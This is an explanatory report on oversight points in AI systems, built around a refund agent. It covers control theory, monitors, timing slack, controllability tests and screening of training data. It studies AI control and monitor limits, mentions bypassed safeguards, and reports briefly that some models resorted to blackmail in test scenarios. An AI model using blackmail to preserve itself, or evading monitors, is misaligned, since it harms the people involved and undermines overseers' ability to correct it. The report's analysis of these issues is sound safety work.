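# Where Oversight Can Be Applied in the Life and Architecture of an AI System

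## Oversight, control and the parts of an AI system

Oversight of an AI system means observing the system, judging what it does and, where needed, having it changed or stopped. An oversight point is any place in the system's life or architecture where someone can read the system, change it, or both. There are many such points. A developer, the organisation that trains a model, can inspect the training text, test the finished model before release, and read the numbers inside it while it runs. A deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, can check its answers, block an action or take the whole system out of service. Oversight points differ in how much someone can see, how much they can change, and when they can act. For example, a check made after a payment has left the bank is too late to stop it.

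The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, distinguishes between AI models, systems and agents. An AI model is a program, often produced by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. An AI agent makes plans, works through several steps and acts on its surroundings with little or no human involvement.

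Even a system that only writes text can cost its deployer money. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a bereavement-fare policy that the airline's chatbot had misstated (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026, *Controllable AI*). An agent with access to payments can do more damage. For example, a retailer's AI agent might handle 10,000 refunds a month, of which 100 are unauthorised, meaning that the retailer's rules did not permit them. If these cost $200 each on average, the retailer would lose $20,000 a month through 1 per cent of its refunds. The other 99 per cent should still reach customers without trouble.

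### One refund request, step by step

A customer writes that a $200 coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a refund. The retailer's software combines this message with the order record, the refund rules and the agent's standing instructions to form the model's input. The software then splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers.

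Amo Alonso and Pavone describe what happens next as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop moves information between tokens, so that the numbers at the word "broken" come to reflect the coffee machine and the date of the order. The network repeats this operation through a stack of layers, and the numbers each layer produces are called activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling rule picks one. The software adds that token to the text and runs the stack again. In the article's example, a short reply to someone booking a flight takes eleven such passes. In the outermost loop, the model acts in the world, someone or something responds, and the response becomes part of the next input.

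Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Here the model might note that the order is twelve days old, that the rules allow thirty, and that the customer sent no photograph. The model then makes a tool call, a structured request to act through other software. It names an operation (issue a refund), an order number and an amount. A tool call is only text, so no money moves until the retailer's payment software carries it out. Much practical oversight depends on this gap between the call and its execution. Once the payment has gone through, the software logs the request, the reasoning, the call and the result.

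The order of these steps determines what a reading can still affect. Activations exist before the token they help to produce, and the tool call exists only after many passes through the network. Commitment is the moment after which a particular consequence can no longer be prevented, and it need not coincide with the payment. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that banks catch some fraud only after it has occurred, yet early enough to reverse the transaction. If the retailer can cancel a refund for an hour, the $200 is not lost until the hour is over, but a confirmation message cannot be undone once the customer has read it. One action can thus have several commitments at different times, so asking whether oversight came "in time" makes little sense without naming the consequence.

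Someone who reads the log a week later has missed every chance to intervene in this refund. Reading it may still keep the next refund from going wrong, if the retailer changes the agent as a result.

### From training data to withdrawal

The request takes seconds or minutes, but the agent that answers it has a much longer history. Manheim and Homewood list the usual stages of system design in order: planning, requirements analysis, design, implementation (which for AI means rounds of data collection and training), deployment and operation. Risk analysis belongs in the planning stage, but they think teams often add it later and do it poorly. They also recommend that teams treat oversight as one of the uses they design the system for. The retailer, for example, would list a supervisor's ability to cancel a refund as a requirement from the start, alongside the agent's ability to issue one.

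Amo Alonso and Pavone describe three stages of training. Pretraining uses a huge, general body of data and gives the model most of its abilities. Supervised fine-tuning then uses a much smaller, selected set of examples to shape how the model responds. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that its own outputs receive higher rewards, which are based on human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. All three stages change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its outputs. A modern model has between a billion and a trillion weights, which stay fixed after training while the model runs.

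A change to the weights affects every later request, but it is slow and happens before anyone knows what a particular customer will write. Amo Alonso and Pavone therefore argue that training alone cannot certify behaviour that depends on circumstances nobody listed in advance. A well-trained model may still handle an unforeseen request well, but the developer has no guarantee that it will, so Amo Alonso and Pavone want something that also acts at run time.

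After training, the developer tests the model and decides whether to release it. The retailer then decides to connect the model to order records and a payment tool. Once the agent is in operation, the retailer may gradually change how it uses the agent. Manheim and Homewood warn that such changes can make oversight ineffective even if no one changes the oversight itself. In their example, a self-driving car's safety plan relies on a passenger who can take the wheel, but the owner later uses the car to transport children. The retailer would make the same mistake if it planned for staff to watch the agent during office hours and later let the agent work through the night.

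The last stage is withdrawal from service, which can come suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the developer Anthropic announced that it would disable its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users after the US government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) adds that the Commerce Department issued the order after officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and that Anthropic had released the models only that Tuesday. A retailer whose agent ran on either model would have lost that model within days of its release, without any say in the decision. Withdrawal is a powerful but blunt measure. It ends all the agent's future refunds, good and bad, and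 recovers none of the money already paid.

### Oversight and control

Writers on AI governance often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood reviewed how management scholars and AI researchers use the two words, then distinguished them by timing and level. In their account, control happens before or during an event and is operational, covering engineering and the day-to-day running of the system. Oversight either comes after the event or belongs to policy and governance. They call the two together "supervision". Control is meant to prevent failures, while oversight detects them, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one.

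In the retailer's case, control includes a limit in the payment software that stops any refund larger than the price of the order, and a clerk who must approve large refunds before they go out. A monthly audit of the log is oversight, and so is the directors' decision to let an agent handle refunds at all. That decision comes before everything else, but it is oversight because it sets policy.

Some arrangements need both oversight and control. For example, a program might notice an odd burst of refunds to new accounts and alert a manager, who then suspends the agent's access to payments. Manheim and Homewood class the detection of anomalies as oversight and the suspension as a control, and they conclude that oversight can prevent harm only through some control. Their rough measure for cases where nothing better exists reflects this by multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation.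 If the retailer's auditors read half of the log, recognise 80 per cent of the unauthorised refunds in that half, and recover the money in a quarter of the cases they recognise, the product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1. They repair 10 of the 100 bad refunds and recover $2,000 of the $20,000. If recovery became impossible, the product would fall to zero, however many bad refunds the auditors recognised.

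Control requires someone either to define in advance what the system may do or to judge its actions in real time, and it fails when harm happens faster than the control can react. For example, a clerk who needs half a minute to read a case cannot stop a payment that clears in two seconds unless the software holds the payment until the clerk has finished.

Whether something counts as oversight or control also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human inspector. If the system is only the machinery, the inspector oversees it from outside and removes the defective goods it produces. If the system also includes the inspector, the same inspection is a control inside it that keeps defective goods from getting out. They think management should choose one description and state it, since the choice affects how people run the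 system and who is accountable for the inspection.

Other authors define control and oversight differently. Song and colleagues define control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop. By that definition, the retailer's monthly audit is part of control if somebody acts on the result, whereas a refund limit that engineers built in from the start may count as development. Song and colleagues concede that control and development overlap, because people disagree about whether a filter around a model is part of the system or a control on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the power to intervene as part of oversight. Its conditions include permission to act, the expertise to act well, willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the circumstances. Under this framework, a clerk who sees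 a bad refund but has no permission to cancel it has deficient oversight, while Manheim and Homewood would say that the clerk has oversight but lacks control.

These are differences of vocabulary, and there is little to gain from deciding which usage is right. From here on, this report uses "oversight" in the wide sense given at the start of this section. It uses "control" for the ability to start, limit, redirect or stop what a system does, before or while the system does it. It uses "policy" and "later review" for the kind of work to which Manheim and Homewood restrict the word "oversight".

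### Observability and controllability

The clerk without permission to cancel can see a problem and cannot move it. Control engineers have an exact account of this predicament. The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the concepts of observability and controllability in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), which nLab's *controllability and observability*, a page in an online mathematics reference, lists as the founding paper. In the simplest setting, time passes in steps and the system obeys two equations:

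x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here x is the state, a list of n numbers. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) describes the state as the least information about the past that is enough to predict the past's effect on the future. The input u is what an operator does to the system, and the output y is what the instruments measure. The matrix A determines how the state changes without input, B determines how inputs affect it, and C determines which parts of it the instruments measure.

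A system is observable if its known inputs and its outputs over a finite time determine its starting state. It is controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. Gilbert (1963) reports this definition of controllability, which Kalman gave earlier.

Both properties can be tested using only the matrices. If the state consists of two numbers and the input stays at zero, the first reading is y(0) = Cx(0) and the next is y(1) = CAx(0). These two equations in two unknowns have a single solution exactly when the matrix [C; CA], with C stacked on top of CA, has rank 2. (The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows, which equals the number of linearly independent columns.) Further readings add no information, because A² is always a linear combination of A and the identity matrix.

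The test for controllability starts the system at zero and applies two inputs. The state after two steps is x(2) = ABu(0) + Bu(1), so the operator can reach any combination of the columns B and AB. These combinations fill the plane exactly when [B, AB] has rank 2. When the state has n numbers, the lists continue up to the power n − 1 of A, and the rank must be n. Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, adds that for systems that move in steps, reaching every state from zero and returning every state to zero are separate properties, which coincide whenever the determinant of A is not zero.

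Now let A = diag(0.9, 0.5), let C = (1, 0), and let B be the column (0, 1). Written out, the system is

x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + u(t)

y(t) = x₁(t)

The determinant of A is 0.45, so the refinement makes no difference here. Since CA = (0.9, 0), the matrix [C; CA] has rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0), which are multiples of each other, so its rank is 1. Since AB is the column (0, 0.5), the matrix [B, AB] has columns (0, 1) and (0, 0.5), and its rank is also 1. The system therefore fails both tests, each for a different state variable, because the instruments measure only x₁ and the input affects only x₂.

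If x₁ starts at 10 and x₂ at 4, the readings run 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, whatever the operator does. An input of −2 brings x₂ to zero in one step and an input of +50 raises it to 52, but the readings are the same in both cases. Here x₁ at least shrinks by itself. If 0.9 is replaced by 1.1, both ranks stay at 1, but x₁ grows from 10 to about 26 in ten steps, and the operator can measure the growth accurately but can't stop it.

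Kalman proved in 1962, and set out again in 1963, that every linear system divides into four parts: one that is both controllable and observable, one that is only controllable, one that is only observable, and one that is neither. An electrical network among his examples has one state that is only controllable and one that is only observable, like the two-state system above. He also showed that the relation between inputs and outputs depends only on the part that is both controllable and observable. The two-state system has no such part, so an engineer who varied the input and watched the output would see no response and might conclude that the input did nothing, when it was in fact moving x₂.

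The retailer can get into a roughly similar position. Its log records refunds exactly, but nobody can now reverse them. A new line in the agent's instructions may change how readily the agent believes customers, but nobody at the retailer measures that. The log makes the agent observable in one respect and the instructions make it controllable in another, but together they still don't let the retailer control its losses, because the things it can see are not the things it can change.

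The theorems do not carry over to language models because they concern linear systems, in which effects add up and double when their causes double. Kalman wrote in 1963 that nothing was known about nonlinear systems. Other mathematicians later extended the theory to them, but language models are a hard case. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that the steps from layer to layer are strongly nonlinear and involve a very large number of dimensions, so the tools for linear systems are not available and engineers can rarely predict a model's behaviour by inspecting its equations. Nobody can write down A, B and C for the refund agent and compute the two ranks. People can take measurements instead, for instance by trying many interventions and recording which behaviours they produce. From here on, observability means how well someone can work out what matters about a system from what is measurable at a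 given point, and controllability means how far action at a point can bring the system to the desired behaviour. Both are matters of degree, and both hold only for the conditions under which someone measured them.

### What people do at an oversight point

Four kinds of work recur in this report. Monitoring means reading signals from a system and flagging what looks wrong. Stability analysis means checking whether the system's behaviour stays close to its instructions and its tested behaviour over time and as conditions vary. Gradual movement away from them is called drift. Correction means changing the model, its instructions or its running computation to return a misbehaving system to the desired behaviour. Authority gating means placing a check outside the model that every proposed action must pass before other software carries it out.

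Monitoring, correction, stability analysis and gates depend on observability and controllability to different degrees. Monitoring needs observability but not controllability. Correction needs controllability, and enough observability to tell whether the change worked. Stability analysis needs repeated readings, since a single one cannot show a trend. A gate requires the least insight into the model. It needs the proposed action, some facts to check it against, and the power to refuse it.

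For the $200 coffee machine, the gate would sit between the tool call and the payment, before the money is committed. This is still a late point to intervene. Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that control over a system's dealings with the world should be the last line of defence, because by then all the inner loops have finished. The gate can stop this refund, but it doesn't change the model, which may well issue the same tool call when the next customer sends the same message.

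## Listing the points and measuring what each allows

A gate in front of the payment software is one place to stop a bad refund. To judge whether it is a good place, the retailer needs a list of the alternatives, with the same four entries for each: what someone can read there, what they can change, how quickly a change takes effect, and what can still be undone.

### Making the list

Safety engineers have a procedure for drawing up such a list, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). As *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes it, the analyst begins with the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that can lead to them. The analyst next models the control structure, showing the controllers, the commands they issue, and the processes that receive those commands. A controller can be a person, a team, a computer program or an AI agent. The analyst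 then works out how each command could become unsafe, and finally what chain of events could cause this. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also covers the feedback that a controller receives from the process, and derives safety constraints by turning each hazard into a state that the system must not enter.

For the retailer, the losses are the $20,000 a month and the goodwill of customers whom staff wrongly refuse. One hazard is an order in the payment queue that breaks the refund rules, and the matching constraint is that the payment software must never execute such an order. The agent sends orders to the payment software, a clerk can cancel them, a manager writes the agent's instructions, and the developer trains the model. The analyst draws each of these commands as an arrow on a diagram, and each should have a feedback arrow beside it. Every arrow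 marks a candidate oversight point. Missing arrows matter too, because a clerk who can cancel orders but gets no notice of them doesn't know which ones to cancel.

Some points of oversight occur over the system's life: training data, training, tests before release, the release decision, the retailer's instructions and tool connections, operation, and later review and withdrawal. Others occur within a single run: the input, the activations, the written reasoning and reply, the tool call, its execution and its result. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) links the two lists by dividing an agent's run into specification, action and inspection. The retailer specifies a task in the agent's instructions, the agent acts, and someone inspects the outcome, much as the developer earlier set a training goal, trained the model and tested it. This parallel can help identify missing checks.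 For example, a careful developer tests a model again after changing it, so the retailer should ask what test follows a change to the instructions.

The list should also include the sequence of actions, because a series of steps can do harm even when the rules permit each one. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, uses this as a main argument against checking requests one at a time. At the retailer, ten partial refunds of $20 on a $150 order would each pass a limit set at the order's price, but together they exceed it. Tallam places checks at seven points in an agent's run, from the forming of a plan to the writing of the audit record. At each point, the software can allow or deny the action, pause the agent, refer the matter to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds,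 or roll it back. A list that records only whether each point can block an action would omit most of these responses.

An inventory for the refund agent might look like this, with invented delays and a payment system that holds each refund for an hour:

| Point | Readable there | Changeable there | Delay before a change takes effect | Still possible to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples | Which examples stay in | Weeks to months | Everything; no refund exists yet |
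| Release decision | Test results | Release, delay or refusal | Days | Everything; no refund exists yet |
| Standing instructions | Their wording and the replies that follow | Rules, limits, permissions | The next request | Future refunds |
| Activations | Every number, for whoever runs the model | Any of those numbers | The current token | The whole refund |
| Reasoning and partial reply | The text so far | The next token, or a fresh start | Under a second | The refund, and any text not yet sent |
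| Tool call | Operation, order number, amount | Approval, refusal, a smaller amount | Milliseconds, or as long as a clerk takes | The refund |
| Sequence of calls | Totals per order and per customer | The agent's permissions | Minutes | Refunds still on hold |
| Payment on hold | Amount, account, time left | Cancellation | Minutes | The money, until the hour ends |
| Log | The complete record | The next version of the agent | Days to weeks | Nothing in that refund |
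| Withdrawal | Whether the agent is running | Whether it runs | Minutes | Refunds still on hold |

The delays are easy to misjudge without testing them. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a control architecture for companies' AI agents, includes quarterly drills in which staff override or switch off agents and someone records how long it takes. A manager who believes that suspending the refund agent takes one minute may learn from a drill that it takes forty, because only one colleague has the necessary login.

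The last column needs equal care. *The CASE Framework* treats rollback as controllability over consequences, meaning that the retailer cannot change a tool call once it has gone out but may be able to reverse the result with a second transaction. How often this is possible depends on the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the company's models, and the company estimates that 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

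That figure is a poor guide for the retailer. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers can often restore an earlier version of a file. A refund agent that confirms each decision by email would make an irreversible call every time. Anthropic also used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls and had to judge each one in isolation, so its estimate cannot include harm that arises only from a sequence of calls.

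### Four nested time scales

Several rows of the table describe the same few seconds at different levels of detail. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe nested loops that run on four time scales, each with its own state and update rule.

At the token scale, the output at position t is a weighted sum over the positions up to t:

y(t) = Σ α(t,τ) v(τ)

Here v(τ) is the content available from token τ, and α(t,τ) is the weight given to that content at position t. When the refund agent writes its decision, these weights determine how much the decision draws on the word "broken" in the customer's message and how much on the thirty-day rule in the instructions.

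At the layer scale, which Amo Alonso and Pavone call depth, the state h(ℓ) is the full set of activations after layer ℓ. Someone who runs the model can add a correction u before the next layer, B, does its work:

h(ℓ+1) = B(h(ℓ) + u(h(ℓ)))

The correction depends on the current activations, so this is feedback in the engineer's sense: a measurement determines the push. At the generation scale, the state s(k) is the text after k steps. The stack of layers F processes that text, and a rule φ picks the next token, possibly under the influence of an intervention u(k):

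s(k+1) = φ(s(k), F(s(k)), u(k))

At the interaction scale, the state c(n) is the context, which grows with each exchange between the model and the world. One exchange has three parts:

a(n) = Φ(c(n))

c(n+1) = ψ(c(n), a(n), ι(n))

ζ(n) = Γ(a(n))

The model produces an action a(n), such as a tool call, through a complete generation Φ. The world responds according to ψ, and an overseer may add an input ι(n), such as a further instruction. The overseer measures ζ(n), a feature of the action such as the amount of the refund.

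A step at any scale finishes only after every loop inside it has finished. If the agent's reasoning and tool call come to 300 tokens and the model has 60 layers, one exchange contains 300 generation steps and 18,000 layer steps. If the exchange takes six seconds, each layer step lasts a third of a millisecond. People can't react that quickly, so they can act on the inner loops only by setting up software beforehand to intervene for them.

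The inner loops offer much better access than the outer one. Whoever runs the model has the activations in memory and can read or overwrite all of them. In the linear system from the previous section, this would amount to making both B and C the identity matrix. The operator could push every component of the state and the instruments would measure every component, so both rank tests would succeed whatever A is. Engineers call this state feedback. The interaction loop runs through the outside world, so what happens next depends on facts that are not in the retailer's memory, such as whether the coffee machine is really broken, what the customer intends, and what the bank's fraud software has concluded. The retailer can read only messages and tool calls and can add only text, an arrangement called output feedback. Amo Alonso and Pavone regard the interaction scale as the hardest of the four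 to govern.

Being able to read every activation doesn't tell an overseer what the activations mean. Each token has thousands of them, and none is labeled as representing, for example, a refund that breaks the rules. Someone must first build a sensor that estimates such a feature from the activations, and the sensor may be wrong. Changing the feature also requires an actuator, which converts a desired change in the feature into a change in the activations (the basis of steering). By contrast, an overseer can directly read a tool call to refund $200 on a given order. Moving inward therefore gives the overseer more time and more complete access, but what the overseer reads is harder to interpret.

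Access also depends on who is looking. A retailer that rents a model through the developer's servers can usually observe only the interaction loop. The developer can observe the inner loops but misses much of the outer one. For example, Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests into one session of agent activity, and it could not tell whether a financial trade that a model ordered was real or part of a test.

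The scales also interfere with one another. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that a correction at a slow scale changes the conditions for every faster loop inside it, yet researchers have so far designed and tested controllers for one scale at a time. If the retailer rewrites the agent's instructions, an activation sensor tuned under the old ones needs retesting.

### Measuring observability

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, made an early attempt to put numbers on some of these entries. They score a system's observability from 0 (a complete black box) to 5 (an AI whose relevant inner workings anyone could easily understand). They score correctability from 0 (impossible) to 5 (trivial), and a system scores high if operators can switch it off without disruption or if a backup can quickly take over. They also record the delay between the AI's output and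 its effect, to the nearest order of magnitude, and how much time people spend watching the system when nothing seems wrong.

Considering delay and attention alongside observability was a good idea, since a perfectly legible system is no safer if nobody looks at it until the damage is done. The scores are matters of judgement, so one assessor could give the refund agent a 2 for observability and another a 4, and no experiment would settle the disagreement. A single score for the system also hides the differences between points that the retailer wants to know about.

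A detection rate is more useful because anyone with suitable cases can repeat the measurement. It is the share of bad cases that a monitor flags. It means little without the false alarm rate, the share of acceptable cases that the monitor also flags, because a monitor that flags everything detects every bad refund. The usual solution is to fix the false alarm rate at a level that staff can handle and then compare detection rates. Of the retailer's 10,000 monthly refunds, 9,900 are acceptable, so a false alarm rate of 1 per cent means 99 needless reviews a month, and 5 per cent means 495. Suppose the clerks can manage 99, and that at this setting a monitor on tool calls flags 60 of the 100 bad refunds, a detection rate of 60 per cent. The retailer can compare this with the rate for a monitor on activations or an audit of the log. With only 100 bad cases, the figure has a margin of error of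 about ten percentage points either way, so an alternative that detects 65 per cent would not be clearly better.

The test cases must contain only what the monitor would have at that moment. In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, Paz (2025) calls this temporal observation discipline, which means keeping later information out of earlier predictions. Paz developed the principle in research on why students drop out of university, but it also applies to refunds. Suppose the retailer tests its monitor on old customer records, and these include a note that the bank closed the account for fraud. If the bank added the note six weeks after the refund, the monitor will do very well in the test and much worse on live refunds, because no such note will exist yet.

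A good average can also hide a type of failure that nobody tested. *The CASE Framework* therefore bases pre-release tests on a declared list of the states the agent can be in, and requires them to cover a minimum share of that list. The retailer might list false damage claims, duplicate claims and instructions hidden in a customer's message, and measure a detection rate for each. Additional readings don't always help, either. Williams and Yampolskiy note that two pressure gauges at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant gave conflicting readings during the 1979 accident, which added to the operators' confusion.

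The other half of the measurement is time. For each flag, the retailer can compute the slack:

slack = time of commitment − (time of flag + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose the payment system holds a refund for 60 minutes. The monitor flags it after 2 minutes, the flag waits 40 minutes in the clerk's queue, the clerk takes 1 minute to read it, and the cancellation takes 5 minutes to go through. The slack is 60 − 48 = 12 minutes. On a busy Saturday the queue might take three hours, and the cancellation would then be more than two hours late even though the monitor was just as fast. If 45 of the 60 flagged refunds have positive slack, the retailer's in-time detection rate is 45 per cent, and that is the number to enter in the inventory.

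### Measuring controllability

For controllability, the equivalent question is whether an overseer's interventions can bring the system to the desired behaviour. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this that tries many interventions on the model and records the resulting behaviour. The test needs no equations for the model's inner workings.

The central concept is the reachable set. Given a starting context c₀, a set I of permitted interventions and n exchanges, it contains every measured value that some sequence of interventions produces:

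R(c₀, I, n) = {z : some ι(0), …, ι(n−1) in I give ζ(n) = z}

If "refusal" is not in this set, no permitted instruction from the retailer will make the agent refuse a refund. The set covers only one starting context, but customers open conversations in many ways. The model is therefore controllable over a range of values only if it can reach all of them from every starting context. A single peculiar opening could make a model fail this test, so Cheng and colleagues also define a looser version, which requires each value to be reachable from at least a share 1 − λ of contexts.

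Nobody can try every intervention, so the test relies on random samples. The analyst divides the range of measured values into Q cells and runs the model repeatedly with randomly drawn interventions, each run being one rollout. The aim is to visit every cell that a random rollout hits with probability at least ε. One such cell escapes J independent rollouts with probability at most (1 − ε)^J, and there are at most Q of them, so the chance of missing any is at most Q(1 − ε)^J. Setting this to a tolerated failure probability δ, and requiring at least one rollout per cell, gives the number of rollouts:

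J ≥ max(Q, log(δ/Q) / log(1 − ε))

For 10 cells with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the second term is log(0.005)/log(0.95) = 103.3, so the analyst needs 104 rollouts. Cheng and colleagues checked this case on Gemma3-4B, a small language model from Google. They used 10,000 responses to approximate the true distribution and repeated the procedure 200 times. The 104 rollouts met the 95 per cent guarantee, and about 40 would have been enough.

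A second formula gives the number of starting contexts. The analyst estimates the reachable set for each sampled context and keeps only the cells that appear in all of them. A cell that fewer than a share 1 − λ of contexts can reach survives J₀ samples with probability below (1 − λ)^J₀. If ω is the tolerated amount of wrongly kept cells, the requirement is:

J₀ ≥ log(ωδ) / log(1 − λ)

With ω = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the number of contexts needed is log(0.005)/log(0.9) = 50.3, which rounds up to 51. At 104 rollouts per context, the test takes 5,304 rollouts.

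Each of the 51 reachable sets has its own 5 per cent chance of being incomplete, so the theorem guarantees the combined result with only about 7 per cent confidence, not 95. The guaranteed confidence is (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)^J₀, where δ₁ is the chance of error allowed for the sample of contexts, δ₂ for each reachable set, and J₀ is the number of reachable sets. With δ₁ and δ₂ both at 0.05, this is 0.95^52. To guarantee 95 per cent overall, the analyst could set δ₁ to 0.025 and δ₂ to 0.00045, which requires 57 contexts with 196 rollouts each, or 11,172 rollouts in total. The software that accompanies *GenCtrl* chooses such a split automatically.

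Keeping only the cells that appear in every sample also makes the test strict. A cell that 92 per cent of contexts can reach satisfies the definition for λ = 0.1, yet it would appear in all 51 samples only about 1.4 per cent of the time. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence than a passed one. Cheng and colleagues state that their estimate never loses a cell that belongs in the set, but this is true only for cells that nearly every context can reach. Amo Alonso and Pavone use a looser rule, keeping any cell that appears in at least a share 1 − λ of the samples, but the argument behind the formula for J₀ depends on the strict rule.

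The choice of ε matters more in practice. At ε = 0.05, the test may miss any behaviour that occurs in fewer than one rollout in twenty, and the retailer's unauthorised refunds occur in one in a hundred. Lowering ε to 0.01 raises the requirement for 10 cells from 104 rollouts to 528, and 0.001 raises it to 5,296. (An example in *GenCtrl* with 8 cells and a threshold of 0.001 gives 2,204, but the formula yields 5,073.) Even then, random sampling is a poor substitute for a fraudster's search for the one wording that works. The test is better suited to checking whether the retailer's ordinary instructions have the intended effect than to proving that no customer can talk the agent into a bad refund.

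Even ordinary instructions are unreliable. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models to write a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, and a separate program scored the result. If the score was off by more than 0.1, the model received a message giving the requested score, the actual score, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Each conversation lasted up to five turns. The researchers also checked by hand that the extreme requests could be met.

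Amo Alonso and Pavone report that Gemma3-4B was not fully controllable under these conditions, since its controllable set covered barely half of the range after five turns. When the first message also contained five worked examples, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Gemma3-4B's weights were identical in both conditions, so controllability must depend on the task and the way of intervening as well as the model.

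Success on one task also did not predict success on another. With five examples, Gemma3-4B could reach any level of formality, but it failed the test for producing an odd or an even number on request. Larger versions of Qwen did better than smaller ones, so these results probably understate what the much larger models behind commercial agents can do. A model may also be able to produce every value without reliably producing the one requested. Two image generators in the study could produce the full range of colour saturation, but the saturation they produced had almost no correlation with the saturation in the request. An overseer needs that correlation, because a setting with unpredictable effects is little use for correcting the system.

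Cheng and colleagues stress that each guarantee holds only for the chosen interventions, measurement and starting contexts. If the retailer replaces the agent's instructions or opens a shop in another country, it must repeat the test. The number of cells can also grow very large when several features matter at once, so Cheng and colleagues suggest simple divisions such as safe and unsafe. For the refund agent, two cells, "refuses" and "pays", may be enough to test whether an instruction works on a sample of improper claims. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this test requires 72 rollouts per starting context.

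### When a reading comes in time

A point can score well for both observability and controllability and still not help with the refund in progress. Whether it helps depends on commitment, which happens at different times for the money and the confirmation message. Deleting data, publishing text, granting someone access and running code on another company's server all commit an agent almost immediately.

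Before commitment, four conditions must hold together for a reading to affect the outcome:

- Signal: the reading arrives while the action is still open and is specific enough to act on. "Unusual activity today" doesn't tell a clerk which refund to cancel.
- Time: enough remains to analyse the reading, decide and intervene, which is the slack computed above.
- Authority: whoever receives the reading can block, delay or change the action, and the agent has no other route to the same result.
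- Policy: a rule fixed in advance states what to do in response, and the response does less harm than the action it prevents. Shutting off a refund agent is cheap, but shutting off a drone in flight may cause the crash.

If one condition fails, the reading cannot change the current case. Many commercial monitoring products have this limit by design. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) calls tools that record an agent's logs and traces inherently retrospective, because they collect data for later inspection and do not influence the agent while it works.

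These conditions overlap with the four factors that Williams and Yampolskiy listed in 2021: delay, observability, attention and the ability to correct. The main addition is policy. The case for the conditions rests on a fairly obvious argument. The only experimental evidence comes from toy simulations, which can show that the scheme is coherent but not how often each condition fails in a real company.

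The retailer can find that out from its own records by following the same 100 bad refunds through all four conditions. In the running example, the monitor flags 60, and 45 of those leave enough time. Suppose 40 of the 45 are small enough for the clerk on duty to cancel without a manager, and the written rules cover 36 of those 40. The arrangement prevents 36 bad refunds and saves $7,200 of the $20,000. Multiplying four separately measured averages could give a very different answer, because the conditions are not independent. For example, if fraudsters prefer instant payment, bad refunds will leave less time than refunds in general.

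The count also shows where an improvement would help. A better monitor could flag at most 40 more refunds at the first step, and some of these would still get through at a later one. Fifteen refunds get through only because the clerk answers too late. The retailer could stop some of them by extending the hold from one hour to four, without changing the model or the monitor, but the other 9,900 customers would wait three hours longer for their money.

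## Training, testing and the decision to release

The retailer has to catch bad refunds one at a time, but the developer can act before any refund is issued. The developer screens the training data, decides what to reward, checks the model while it trains, tests the result and then decides whether to release it. At each step, the developer can tell more about what the finished model will do, but changing the model takes more work.

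### Screening the data

The developer can easily read and delete any example before training starts. Training on an example leaves small traces of it across billions of weights, and the reliable way to remove them is to train again without it.

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the refund agent on 50,000 old customer-service conversations, and in 500 of them a clerk granted a refund against the rules. A screening program that catches 90 per cent of the bad conversations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the good ones removes 450 bad conversations and 990 good ones. Of the 48,560 that remain, 50 are bad, so the bad share falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Someone could read a sample of the deletions in an afternoon and adjust the program. But nobody can tell from the text whether the remaining 50 are enough to teach the agent to grant refunds against the rules, because that shows only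 in the trained model.

It is also hard to know what to screen for. Some of Anthropic's models resorted to blackmail in tests with invented scenarios. The company believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. A filter for weapon recipes or private data would miss such text, and a filter that removed it would also remove a good deal of science fiction. Harmful data can pass safety screening, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

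### Shaping the reward

The rewards in reinforcement learning come from a grader, a person or program that scores the model's outputs. The developer can read every output and score. Rewriting the scoring rule is easy before the run starts, but changing it halfway through may mean repeating part of the training.

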